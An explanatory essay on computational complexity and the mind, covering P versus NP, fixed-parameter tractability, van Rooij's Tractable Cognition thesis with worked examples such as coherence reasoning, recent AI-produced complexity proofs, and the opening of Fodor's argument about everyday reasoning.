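# P versus NP and the Limits of Explaining and Simulating the Mind

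## What P versus NP says, and how it came to be applied to minds

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. Its central open question, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computer scientists gave the question its modern form in the early 1970s. Since the 1980s, philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have used the theory to argue about minds. Some have concluded that people cannot reason in the way a given theory describes, some that science will never find certain explanations of thought, and some that nobody can build a machine with a human-like mind. All these arguments depend on a small set of definitions, and much of the disagreement is about whether a definition fits the case.

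### Problems, instances and growth

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with a required answer for every possible input, and an instance is one particular input. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that gives the right answer on every instance, including the hard ones.

The subset sum problem is to decide, given a list of whole numbers and a target, whether some of the numbers add up exactly to the target. One instance is the list 3, 9, 14, 20, 31 with the target 37, and the answer is yes, because 3 + 14 + 20 = 37. Anyone given those three numbers can check them with a single sum. Finding them can take much longer with the obvious algorithm, which lists every subset and adds each one up. Each number is either in or out, so a list of n numbers has 2^n subsets, which is 32 for this list and about 10^18 for a list of 60. At a billion checks a second, a list of 60 numbers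 takes about 37 years and a list of 100 takes about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

One faster algorithm splits the list into two halves, works out every sum that each half can make, and looks for one sum from each half that together hit the target. The best methods for subset sum take roughly 2^(n/2) steps, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). At the same billion steps a second, 60 numbers now take about a second and 100 take about two weeks, but 200 take 4 × 10^13 years again. The faster method doubles the length of list that is feasible, but its running time still grows exponentially.

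The wall comes from exponential growth, in which each extra item multiplies the work by a constant. In polynomial growth the work rises no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Iris van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, in *Cognition and Intractability*, a textbook on complexity for cognitive scientists, give running times for a device that performs 100 steps a second:

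| Input size n | n² steps | 2^n steps | n! steps (every possible ordering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 10.1 hours |
| 20 | 4 seconds | 2.9 hours | 7.7 × 10^6 centuries |
| 30 | 9 seconds | 4.1 months | 8.4 × 10^20 centuries |
| 40 | 16 seconds | 3.5 centuries | 2.6 × 10^36 centuries |
| 100 | 1.7 minutes | 4.0 × 10^18 centuries | 3.0 × 10^146 centuries |

Faster hardware changes the exponential column very little. A device ten million times as fast can handle a list only about 23 numbers longer in the same time, since 2^23 is a little over eight million. A hundred billion checkers working in parallel, roughly one for each neuron in a human brain, would add only 36 numbers to the list.

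Complexity theorists therefore count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists the convention's obvious weaknesses in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. An algorithm that took 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one that took n^10000, and some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential. He defends the convention partly because polynomial time has usually turned out to mean "efficient in practice", and partly because whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time almost never depends on how the computer stores its data or how many memory tapes it has.

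That stability lets the theory apply to brains, which look nothing like the idealized machines in the proofs. Applying it still requires assuming that no brain has an exponential speed advantage over an ordinary computer, which is a claim about physics that nobody can prove as a theorem. Quantum computers are the most likely exception, since they can factor large numbers in polynomial time and no known method for ordinary computers can. But in an interview for *The Limits of Computability* in Communications of the ACM, the mathematician Avi Wigderson saw "no hint" that they could solve the hardest problems in NP.

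### P, NP and NP-hardness

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time, given a solution. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", though it is often misread as "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that can find the answer can also confirm it. Subset sum is in NP, but the definition requires a quick check only for "yes" answers. With the target 38, the list above has no solution, and proving that takes more than checking a single sum.

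A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another. For example, to find out whether a list of numbers divides into two groups with equal sums, one can halve the list's total and ask whether some subset adds up to that amount. The second question is an instance of the subset sum problem, so any fast method for subset sum would also answer the first. Subset sum is therefore at least as hard as the equal-groups problem. To prove that a new problem is hard, one has to translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Translating the new problem into a hard one doesn't show that the new problem is hard, because easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

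A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that such problems exist. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies every clause. Researchers have since proved that tens of thousands of other problems are NP-hard, including subset sum. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

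NP-hardness is a property of a problem, not of a single instance. It concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of each size, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most of the instances people meet are easy.

Problems that no algorithm can solve are called uncomputable. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure, however much time and memory it has, can tell for every program and every input whether the program will eventually stop. Turing and Alonzo Church used results of this kind to rule out the mechanical procedure David Hilbert had hoped for, which would decide the truth of any mathematical statement.

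Kurt Gödel saw that this left a second question open. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses at length, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always decide this by trying every string of that length, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. Gödel wondered whether a machine could do it in a number of steps proportional to n or n². If so, he wrote, machines could completely replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Aaronson points out that if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, Gödel's question becomes P versus NP. One of the first known statements of the problem was therefore already about how much of a mind's work a machine could do.

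### Where the question stands

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, though most specialists believe that P and NP differ. Gasarch gives two reasons for this belief in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have tried and failed to find fast algorithms for NP-hard problems, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He had drafted this passage two years earlier and found the second reason more compelling. The events of autumn 2026 supported his view, because several other assumptions that rested mainly on failed attempts to refute them were disproved within weeks.

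An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refutes two of these assumptions, and the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it in a paper of October 2026. The first assumption was that no algorithm substantially improves on n² steps for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The second was that no algorithm substantially improves on n³ steps for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Both problems were already known to be in P, so the result does not affect NP-hardness.

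The third assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT with n letters requires at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. In late October, OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that it is false. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm is still far from polynomial, with an exponent that grows only a little more slowly than n. Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity that the algorithm gives nothing new for subset sum, because translating subset sum into 3-SAT adds too many letters. Theorems that relied on the hypothesis to calculate precisely how many steps a task requires are no longer supported, although their conclusions may still be true. Theorems that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

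The new algorithm also shows that a growth rate may be a poor guide to how an algorithm performs on inputs of realistic size. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

A larger step came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant had proposed in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products, each with one number from every row and column, and half of the products carry a minus sign. The permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. For the table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 =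 −2 and the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. For an n-by-n table, both sums have n! terms when written out in full, but the determinant has a shortcut that needs only polynomially many additions and multiplications. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas with such a shortcut, and VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent.

The two companies' AI systems proved that the permanent has no such shortcut. Aaronson (2026) gives the bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In Anthropic's version, the number of operations grows at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3). Any polynomial n^c equals 2 raised to c × log n, so the bound eventually exceeds it, though the bound is still well short of exponential.

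The proof does not settle P versus NP because, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it covers only calculations that add and multiply whole quantities. An ordinary computer can also work on individual bits, and nobody has shown that this gives no advantage. The two settings already differ on related questions. Deciding whether a simple logical circuit can ever output "true" is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), while deciding whether an algebraic circuit ever outputs anything but zero can be done quickly with a randomized method.

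Specialists disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Fortnow still expects none in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that for the first time he felt a proof was "not far".

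Most of the hardness results that people apply to minds therefore depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP. A problem can be proved NP-hard without that assumption, but concluding that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it requires the assumption. The assumption is reasonable, and van Rooij and colleagues adopt it openly. A proof either way would change these arguments less than one might expect, because it might not settle which problems can be solved in practice. Fortnow observes on Computational Complexity that P could equal NP by way of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that P ≠ NP could hold while existing software works well on the problems people care about.

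### Marr's levels of explanation

To apply P versus NP to a mind, one has to say what the mind computes. Cognitive scientists usually do this within a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr set out in the early 1980s. A computational-level theory specifies which function a capacity computes, i.e. which output goes with which input. An algorithmic-level theory specifies the steps that lead from input to output. An implementation-level theory specifies how neurons or transistors carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register, which performs addition at the computational level. At the algorithmic level it might add in decimal or in binary, and many different mechanisms could implement either.

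A computational-level theory does not mention steps, but anyone who proposes one is committed to there being some algorithm that computes the function in the time people actually take. Arguments about the number of steps therefore apply to it. If P ≠ NP, a proof that the function is NP-hard rules out every polynomial-time algorithm for it, so a critic can use the proof without knowing which algorithm the brain is supposed to run.

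van Rooij and colleagues show how this works with a customer who picks toppings for a pizza. Thirty toppings allow more than a billion combinations. Suppose the theory is that the customer picks the combination with the highest value. If any combination may have any value whatever, the only way to be sure of the best is to consider them all, which at 100 a second takes about four months. This conclusion does not even need P ≠ NP, because values without any pattern give no grounds for skipping a combination.

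Now suppose that the value of a pizza is the sum of the values of its toppings. The customer can go down the list once and take everything they like. This is fast, but it produces an overloaded pizza and can't account for someone who likes pineapple and olives but dislikes them together. A third version of the theory adds a bonus or penalty for each pair of toppings. It is more realistic than the second and far more orderly than the first, but it is NP-hard. All three are computational-level theories of the same everyday choice, and in ordinary language all three would be stated as "people choose what they like best". Whether the theory is tractable depends on the details of the formal version.

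### From uncomputability to cost

The best-known attempts to draw conclusions about minds from theorems about computation rely on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from it in 1961 that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, which no machine following the system's rules can do. The usual reply is that the sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and that people cannot be certain of the consistency of a system rich enough to capture their own reasoning. Arguments from computational complexity mostly assume that the mind is a computing system and infer what it cannot do. They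 also depend on quantities that play no part in Gödel's theorem, such as how long the input is, how much time is available and how often the answer has to be right.

Aaronson justifies the change of subject by arguing that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, so the important question is which of them can be computed with a feasible amount of time and memory. Philosophers were slow to take up this question. When he wrote his essay, a standard archive of philosophy listed 32 papers under "computational complexity", and most of them analysed systems of logic. One exception was Christopher Cherniak, who argued in the 1980s against the idea that a rational agent keeps all its beliefs consistent. The textbook way to check consistency is with a truth table, which has 2^n lines for n independent statements and so quickly becomes too long to work through. In 1990 Gregory Cooper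 proved that a general form of reasoning with probabilities is NP-hard, which raised the same difficulty for theories that describe thought as probabilistic calculation.

### The form the arguments share

Arguments from cost differ a great deal in subject, but they have the same four parts:

1. A theorem, to the effect that some exactly defined problem is NP-hard or expensive in some other sense.
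2. A linking premise, i.e. the claim that this problem is the one that a mind, a scientist or an engineer actually faces.
3. A premise about instances and resources: that the inputs are large and varied enough to include hard ones, that time and memory are short, and that the answer has to be exactly right, or nearly so.
4. A conclusion about a limit.

In the pizzeria, the theorem is that choosing the best combination is NP-hard when pairs of toppings interact. The linking premise is that customers solve this problem. The premise about instances and resources is that menus are long, many toppings interact, and customers always find the best pizza within a minute or two. Together with P ≠ NP, these imply that customers do something impossible. Since customers do choose pizzas, at least one of the premises must be false. People may settle for a pizza that is good enough, or only a few toppings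 may interact. In the second case, the problem may be fixed-parameter tractable, which means it can be solved quickly as long as the number of interacting toppings stays small.

The theorem is rarely in doubt, so the dispute is usually about which premise to give up. A hardness proof can also support quite different conclusions, depending on whether anyone has performed the task. If everyone agrees that people perform it, the proof counts against the theory of how they do it. If nobody has performed it yet, as with building an artificial mind, the proof may look like evidence that nobody ever will.

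The limit can apply to the mind that does the computing, to the scientist who wants to explain that mind, or to the engineer who wants to build or simulate one. Each faces a different problem. A customer choosing a meal starts with a menu. The scientist starts with a body of observations and must produce a theory that accounts for them. The engineer may start with a set of training examples and must produce a working program. Their resources also differ. The customer uses a few seconds of one brain's activity, while the scientist may have decades for research and the engineer a building full of processors.

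A limit on one of them does not imply a limit on the others. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps by the school method, while the fastest known way for an ordinary computer to recover two large primes from their product takes a number of steps that grows far faster than any polynomial. A device can therefore be quick to run but very slow to work out from its outputs, and a brain might be such a device. Engineers also often build systems they cannot explain, so a proof that explaining a system is intractable would not show that building it is. The computer scientist Luis von Ahn told Communications of the ACM that training tends to produce systems that are "completely incomprehensible" in algorithmic terms, and Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that there is still no real idea why neural networks are as powerful as they are.

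Some writers invoke P versus NP without applying a theorem. A literal application needs a defined set of inputs, a measure of their size and a rule that fixes the right output for each. The pizza theories have all three. Aaronson says that P = NP would be as if anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one, but he offers this as an analogy and specifies none of the three. Wigderson goes further. He likens the scientist's or sculptor's "aha!" moment to an NP problem, since no routine method produces the solution, yet its finder recognizes it at once. He regards this as more than a metaphor, because if the brain is a computer, leaps of intuition must be the results of reasonably efficient computations. That conclusion follows, but it applies to anything a brain does, and it does not identify any NP-hard problem that a scientist or sculptor has solved. To derive a limit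 on insight from the resemblance, someone would have to define the problem and show that it is the one people face.

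## The claim that minds compute only what is tractable

A brain has a limited number of neurons and a limited time in which to act. If a theory says people compute a function that no brain could compute within those limits, the theory is wrong as it stands. Cognitive scientists call this principle the Tractable Cognition thesis. It holds that human minds compute only tractable functions, which is stricter than the older requirement that the functions be computable at all. An algorithm that takes three centuries to recognise a face meets the older requirement, but people can't be using it to recognise faces.

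Iris van Rooij, who later co-wrote *Cognition and Intractability*, developed the claim in her doctoral dissertation, *Tractable Cognition* (van Rooij, 2003). The dissertation first states the claim without defining "tractable" mathematically, then compares two candidate definitions. Later authors usually cite her 2008 journal article, which sets out the argument again.

The thesis assumes that people can do what they evidently do. Some researchers argue that tractability can't be a limit on people, because people perform tasks that the best current theories model as intractable. Van Rooij replies that anyone who thinks the brain computes must then conclude either that the theory misdescribes the task or that the definition of "tractable" is wrong.

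### Polynomial time as the limit

The philosopher Marcello Frixione argued in 2001 that all the functions minds compute can be computed in polynomial time, and urged psychologists to reject computational-level theories that break this limit. Van Rooij named his proposal the P-Cognition thesis and found versions of it in earlier work on learning, vision, reasoning and decision-making. The thesis still had firm supporters after her dissertation. In 2008, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues wrote that the need for real-world tractability "eliminates NP-hard models that lead to computational explosion" (quoted in Pantsar, 2020, *Descriptive Complexity, Computational Tractability, and the Logical and Cognitive Foundations of Mathematics*).

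Some researchers who accept the P-Cognition thesis have responded to hardness proofs by abandoning a whole approach. Because checking a set of beliefs for logical consistency is NP-hard, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater concluded that logic was the wrong basis for a theory of everyday reasoning and turned to probability instead. Van Rooij considers this unreasonable, because a proof that one function is hard does not refute the framework used to define it. Oaksford and Chater admitted that probabilistic reasoning has hardness results too.

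John Tsotsos found that visual search is NP-complete if the visual system works only upwards from the image. He kept his framework but revised the theory, adding knowledge that flows downwards and narrows the search. Others leave the theory unchanged and suppose that people approximate it with rules of thumb. Van Rooij favours revising the theory, arguing that if a function is too hard to compute in full generality, people must be computing some restricted version of it, and theorists should work out which.

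She argues that the P-Cognition thesis is too restrictive. The usual analysis measures an input only by its total size, but the inputs to a mental capacity have many features, which can differ greatly in size. A trial may produce hundreds of statements but only a handful of contradictions. If a procedure's running time grows very quickly with the number of contradictions but slowly with the number of statements, a juror could perhaps carry it out, even though the problem is NP-hard. In that case, a psychologist who insisted on polynomial time would reject a true theory.

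### Fixed-parameter tractability

Rod Downey and Michael Fellows had already developed a branch of complexity theory that deals with such cases. It picks out some feature of the input, the parameter k, and measures running time in terms of both k and the input size n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for k if some algorithm solves every instance in at most

f(k) × n^c steps,

where c is a constant that does not depend on k, and f is a function of k alone. The function f may grow as fast as it likes. The name is a little misleading, since k can vary from one instance to the next just as n does.

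Suppose a host has a guest list of 1,000 people, some of whom have quarrelled with one another. The host wants to remove at most 10 names so that no two people left on the list have quarrelled. This is an instance of Vertex Cover, an NP-hard problem. A search through every possible guest list would cover 2^1000 lists, or roughly 10^301.

The host can do much better by picking any two enemies who are both still on the list. At least one of them must be struck off, so the host tries striking off each in turn, and in each case repeats the process with another pair of enemies. Since the host may strike off only ten names, the search can branch at most ten times in a row, which gives at most 2^10 = 1,024 final possibilities. If the work on each is proportional to the length of the list, the whole search takes about 2^10 × 1,000 steps, or roughly a million.

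The host can also shrink the problem before starting. Anyone with more than ten enemies must be struck off, because keeping that person would mean striking off all their enemies. People without enemies can stay. Once the host has dealt with both groups, a solution is possible only if at most 10 × 11 = 110 people remain. The exponential search therefore covers at most 110 people, whether the original list had a thousand names or a million.

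A small parameter does not always help this much. If the host wants a committee of ten such that every other guest knows at least one member, the obvious method is to try every group of ten. For a committee of size k chosen from n guests, the running time grows as n^k. This is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent rises with k, so the method does not meet the definition. Most complexity theorists believe that no method for this problem can meet it, but their belief rests on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Positive results such as the one for the guest list need no such assumption, because each is an algorithm that anyone can check.

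| Input size n | Parameter k | 2^k × n steps | n^k steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2.1 × 10^7 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^5 | 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^301 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 10^60 | 1.1 × 10^301 |

In the top row, where the parameter is as large as the input, the fixed-parameter method is worse than exhaustive search.

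van Rooij proposed this definition of tractability for cognitive science under the name of the FPT-Cognition thesis. It holds that the functions minds compute are fixed-parameter tractable for some parameters that are small in practice. Every problem in P meets the condition for any parameter, so the thesis allows everything the P-Cognition thesis allows and more besides.

Van Rooij's thesis depends heavily on the words "small in practice", which she concedes make it less formal than its rival. Without them it would be empty, because the size of the whole input can always serve as the parameter. How small the parameter must be depends on f. For example, a running time of 2^(k!) × n satisfies the definition, but its first factor is about 10^36 when k is only 5. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) likewise acknowledges that treating fixed-parameter tractable problems as efficiently solvable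 takes some judgement, though it adds that most known algorithms of this kind have reasonable growth functions.

Whether a parameter is small is an empirical question, so a theorist can't save a hard theory just by finding a convenient parameter and declaring it small. Someone can count the contradictions in real trials, and if there are hundreds, the theory again faces the objection that its computation is intractable.

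### Coherence, from definition to revision

In 1998 the philosopher Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proposed that much of human reasoning consists of making beliefs fit together as well as possible. They applied the idea to jurors reaching a verdict, scientists choosing between hypotheses, people judging one another's character, and the visual system settling on one interpretation of an ambiguous picture. Van Rooij used this theory as one of her main test cases.

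The theory starts with a set of propositions and weighted constraints between some pairs of them. A constraint is positive if the two propositions support each other, such as a hypothesis and the evidence it explains, and negative if they conflict. The reasoner divides the propositions into accepted and rejected. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both propositions on the same side, and a negative constraint if it puts them on opposite sides. The reasoner's task is to find the division with the greatest total weight of satisfied constraints.

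Suppose money has gone missing from an office safe, and a juror is considering three propositions: someone opened the safe with a key (K), the manager took the money (M), and the cashier took the money (C). Either accusation would explain the use of a key, so K has a positive constraint of weight 3 with M and one of weight 2 with C. The accusations compete, so M and C have a negative constraint of weight 4. Accepting K and M and rejecting C satisfies two constraints and scores 3 + 4 = 7. Accepting K and C and rejecting M scores 6, and accepting all three scores 5. No way of accepting and rejecting the propositions satisfies all three constraints, and 7 is the highest possible score.

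Swapping the accepted and rejected claims leaves every score unchanged, so a juror who rejected K and M and accepted only C would also score 7, despite the evidence. Thagard addressed this with variants of the theory that either give extra weight to accepting evidence or require the reasoner to accept it.

With n propositions there are 2^n divisions, too many to check one by one when n is large. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that no fast method can always find the best division if P ≠ NP. They used a reduction from Max-Cut, which was already known to be NP-hard. Max-Cut takes a network of points joined by weighted links and asks for a division of the points into two groups that maximizes the total weight of the links between the groups. In the reduction, each point becomes a proposition and each link becomes a negative constraint of the same weight. A division then satisfies exactly the constraints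 whose links run between the groups, so the best division for coherence is also the best cut. A fast method for coherence would therefore also solve Max-Cut quickly.

Thagard later wrote that coherence problems are inherently intractable. Van Rooij objects that this does not follow from the proof, which shows that the general problem is hard. Particular kinds of coherence problem can still be easy. If every constraint is positive, for instance, the reasoner can satisfy them all by accepting everything.

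The task is also easy, though less trivially so, when some division of the propositions satisfies every constraint in the network. The reasoner can start by accepting any proposition, then follow the constraints outwards, placing each new proposition on the side its constraint requires. This takes about n² steps at most. Van Rooij's example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people see in one of two orientations. Each corner supports the corners that would lie on the same face, front or back, and conflicts with the others. Both ways of seeing the cube satisfy every constraint, so the task is easy no matter how many negative constraints the network contains.

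The proof also does not automatically cover problems that resemble coherence. A juror may only need to know whether at least one best division accepts the defendant's innocence. When van Rooij wrote her dissertation, she did not know whether that question was NP-hard.

The hardness proof uses networks in which every constraint is negative, and networks with only positive constraints are trivial to solve. Van Rooij therefore suspected that the difficulty came from the number of negative constraints, and she proved that this number is enough to account for it. Her algorithm first finds the contested propositions, those with at least one negative constraint, and tries all 2^p ways of accepting or rejecting them, where p is the number of contested propositions.

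Once each contested proposition has been accepted or rejected, the undecided ones have only positive constraints. The best placement for them separates the accepted propositions from the rejected ones while breaking links of the smallest possible total weight. This is the Min-Cut problem, which, unlike Max-Cut, has an algorithm that takes about n³ steps. The whole procedure takes about 2^p × n³ steps, so coherence is fixed-parameter tractable for p. Since each conflict involves two propositions, coherence is also fixed-parameter tractable for the number of conflicts.

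With 100 propositions, ten of them contested, this comes to about 10^9 steps, compared with 10^30 for trying every division. A brain that could spread the work over tens of billions of neurons might manage 10^9 steps in a reasonable time, but not 10^30.

Under the revised theory, people maximise coherence on networks with few contested propositions. This claim is stronger than the original and suggests a new prediction, that the difficulty of reaching a verdict should depend much more on the number of conflicts than on the number of statements. By van Rooij's formula, a case with 200 statements, 5 of them contested, needs at most about 3 × 10^8 steps, while a case with 60 statements, 30 of them contested, may need 2 × 10^14. Extra testimony that contradicts nothing should therefore make a verdict only slightly harder for jurors to reach.

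This prediction is an inference from her analysis, and the dissertation does not test it experimentally. It is also looser than the formula makes it look, because the step counts are upper limits and some cases with many conflicts may have an easy structure, as the Necker cube does. To test it, an experimenter would have to vary the conflicts and the structure separately.

Researchers have since analyzed other theories in the same way. In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues looked for what makes a theory of how people draw analogies intractable. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a survey of work on categorization, language and social reasoning, describes several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails and fixed-parameter tractability gives a better account. It also describes a case of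 social reasoning in which the difficulty people experience does not match the computational complexity.

### Bounded inputs and human methods

Complexity classes describe how running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily long, but people only deal with inputs of limited length. On short inputs, an exponential procedure can be faster than a polynomial one. For example, 2^n is smaller than n^10 for every n from 2 to 58. Pantsar concludes that a function outside P may still be a good model of what people do, as long as the inputs are short enough. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, gives the example of logical consistency. Checking an arbitrary set of sentences may be infeasible, but checking a set small enough to hold in working memory is easy.

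van Rooij accepts the point for tasks whose whole input is small, and notes that her thesis already classes such tasks as tractable. Her disagreement is about how common they are. In a reply that Pantsar reports, she and her co-authors warn that the inputs to a capacity in real life may be far larger than the small sets of items that psychologists use in the laboratory. Pantsar thinks the concern legitimate but takes it as a reason to find out what the relevant sizes are, since the senses can take in only so much.

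The answer probably differs between capacities. Mental arithmetic involves a few digits at a time, so a growth rate is little help in understanding it. But someone revising their beliefs after a surprise may have thousands of other relevant beliefs. The objection is therefore strong against a single rule for all capacities, but much weaker against applying hardness proofs to theories of belief.

A related worry is that hardness proofs concern the worst case, which people may seldom meet. Mole illustrates this with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling blocks into complete lines. Some questions about the best way to play are NP-hard, but the proof translates logic problems into specially designed sequences of blocks, so it doesn't show how well a brain could handle the random sequences that players actually get. Van Rooij replies that if the hard cases never arise, people are solving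 a restricted problem, which has a worst case of its own. This is correct, but the theorist must still describe the restriction, and Mole points out that scientists rarely know how often hard cases arise.

Pantsar also argues against a strict limit at P. Complexity classes assume the best possible algorithm for each problem, whereas people doing mathematics draw diagrams, move symbols around on paper and use methods that are far from the best. This is true, but it doesn't help a theory that requires the mind to solve a problem that is too hard. A human method that always gets the right answer can't be faster than the best algorithm, so if the best algorithm is too slow, the human method is too. Pantsar's point does imply that people may be unable to solve some problems in P, and some psychologists already hold that view. Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt, for instance, considered anything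 that grows faster than n² too complicated for a mind. Van Rooij answers that the growth rate alone doesn't determine which procedure is quicker. When k is 10, a procedure that takes 2^k + n steps is quicker than one that takes n² steps on every input of 33 items or more.

Pantsar's main example comes from logic. First-order logic can make general statements about individual objects, and second-order logic can also make them about sets and properties of objects. Under certain technical conditions, first-order logic extended with recursive definitions expresses exactly the questions in P. A basic form of second-order logic expresses exactly those in NP. If P ≠ NP, a strict P-Cognition thesis seems to imply that second-order logic can't model mathematical thinking. Yet mathematicians use second-order logic freely and need it to express many of their central concepts.

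The example shows how a rule about complexity classes can go wrong when someone applies it without checking what people do. Mathematicians work with short formulas, and they don't decide every question that their language can express. Pantsar accepts that some problems are too complex for the brain, but he proposes treating P as a guideline and judging each case by the methods and input sizes people use. He notes that cognitive scientists already work this way, since many theories known to be NP-hard remain in use. His position is compatible with the FPT-Cognition thesis, as he says. Under both, the verdict on a theory depends on measurements of its inputs.

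### Brains and Turing machines

All these results concern Turing machines, the idealized computers of complexity theory. Applying them to brains relies on the assumption, called the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, that no brain has an exponential speed advantage over an ordinary computer. Mole thinks this assumption is safe for cognitive science because he considers the brain too large and too warm for quantum effects to matter. Those who disagree with him about the brain would still need a theory of what quantum computers can't do.

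Neurons work in parallel, but a fixed number of parallel processors does little to offset exponential growth in computing time. Van Rooij points out that the number of processors would have to grow exponentially too, and the brain would soon run out of room for them.

Chance does not obviously help either. The class NP takes its name from an imaginary "nondeterministic" machine, which counts as solving a problem if any of its possible sequences of steps leads to the answer. If only one sequence in 2^60 leads to the answer, a real machine that chose its steps at random would find it on about one try in 10^18. Random choices can be useful in other ways, but a theory that relies on them still has to explain how they produce the answer in a realistic time.

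A more radical objection is that thinking is not computation at all. Some mental processes may never produce an output and so may not compute any function, and van Rooij agrees that her analysis does not apply to those. For other mental processes, she thinks even a sceptic can use the Tractable Cognition thesis to test the view that thinking is computation. If scientists kept trying tractable descriptions of human thought and none fit, that would be evidence against this view.

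### What a hardness proof excludes

Researchers have produced hardness proofs for theories in nearly every part of cognitive science. Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, used them against symbolic theories, and advocates of probability used them against logic. Later proofs covered connectionist and probabilistic theories too, and even heuristic theories, which many had praised as tractable. In *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, van Rooij (2015) argues that such proofs give little help in deciding which framework is right, because any framework general enough to describe the mind will contain intractable theories.

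Van Rooij distinguishes three ways in which a theory can fail to fit a capacity. It may mischaracterise the capacity, so that its outputs differ from people's. It may undergeneralise, giving the right output for every input it covers but leaving out some that people can handle. Or it may overgeneralise, giving the right output for every input that people can handle but also covering inputs that they can't. An overgeneralised theory may be NP-hard even though the capacity is tractable, because the hard inputs may all be among the extra ones. Widening the inputs of an intractable theory never makes it tractable, so a theorist whose theory has been proved NP-hard can look instead for a narrower version that is tractable and still covers what people do. She expects many true theories to lie close to the boundary between tractable and intractable, since describing a human capacity takes a rich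 theory, and rich theories tend to become intractable when their inputs are unrestricted.

A hardness proof, together with P ≠ NP and a premise about the inputs, rules out the claim that people compute a particular function over a particular range of inputs. It does not show that the capacity is beyond explanation, which would require showing that no tractable theory, including any restricted or reformulated version of the original, matches what people do. Thagard and Verbeurgt's proof did not show this for coherence, since limiting the number of conflicts makes their theory tractable. Experiments would have to test whether people reason as the restricted theory describes.

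## Fodor's claim that everyday reasoning escapes computational explanation

A hardness proof counts against one theory of what people compute. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued much more broadly, and without such a proof, that the main computational approach to the mind would explain perception and language but not ordinary thinking, i.e. deciding what to believe and what to do. He had done much to found that approach himself. He introduced the argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and sharpened it in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), a reply to Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works*.

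The classical computational theory of mind holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols, and that these operations depend only on the symbols' form. Samuels, in *Classical Computational Models*, compares this with the multiplication children learn at school. The rules apply to the written numerals, so someone who switched to Roman numerals would need new rules. The rules give correct answers because they are consistent with what the numerals stand for.

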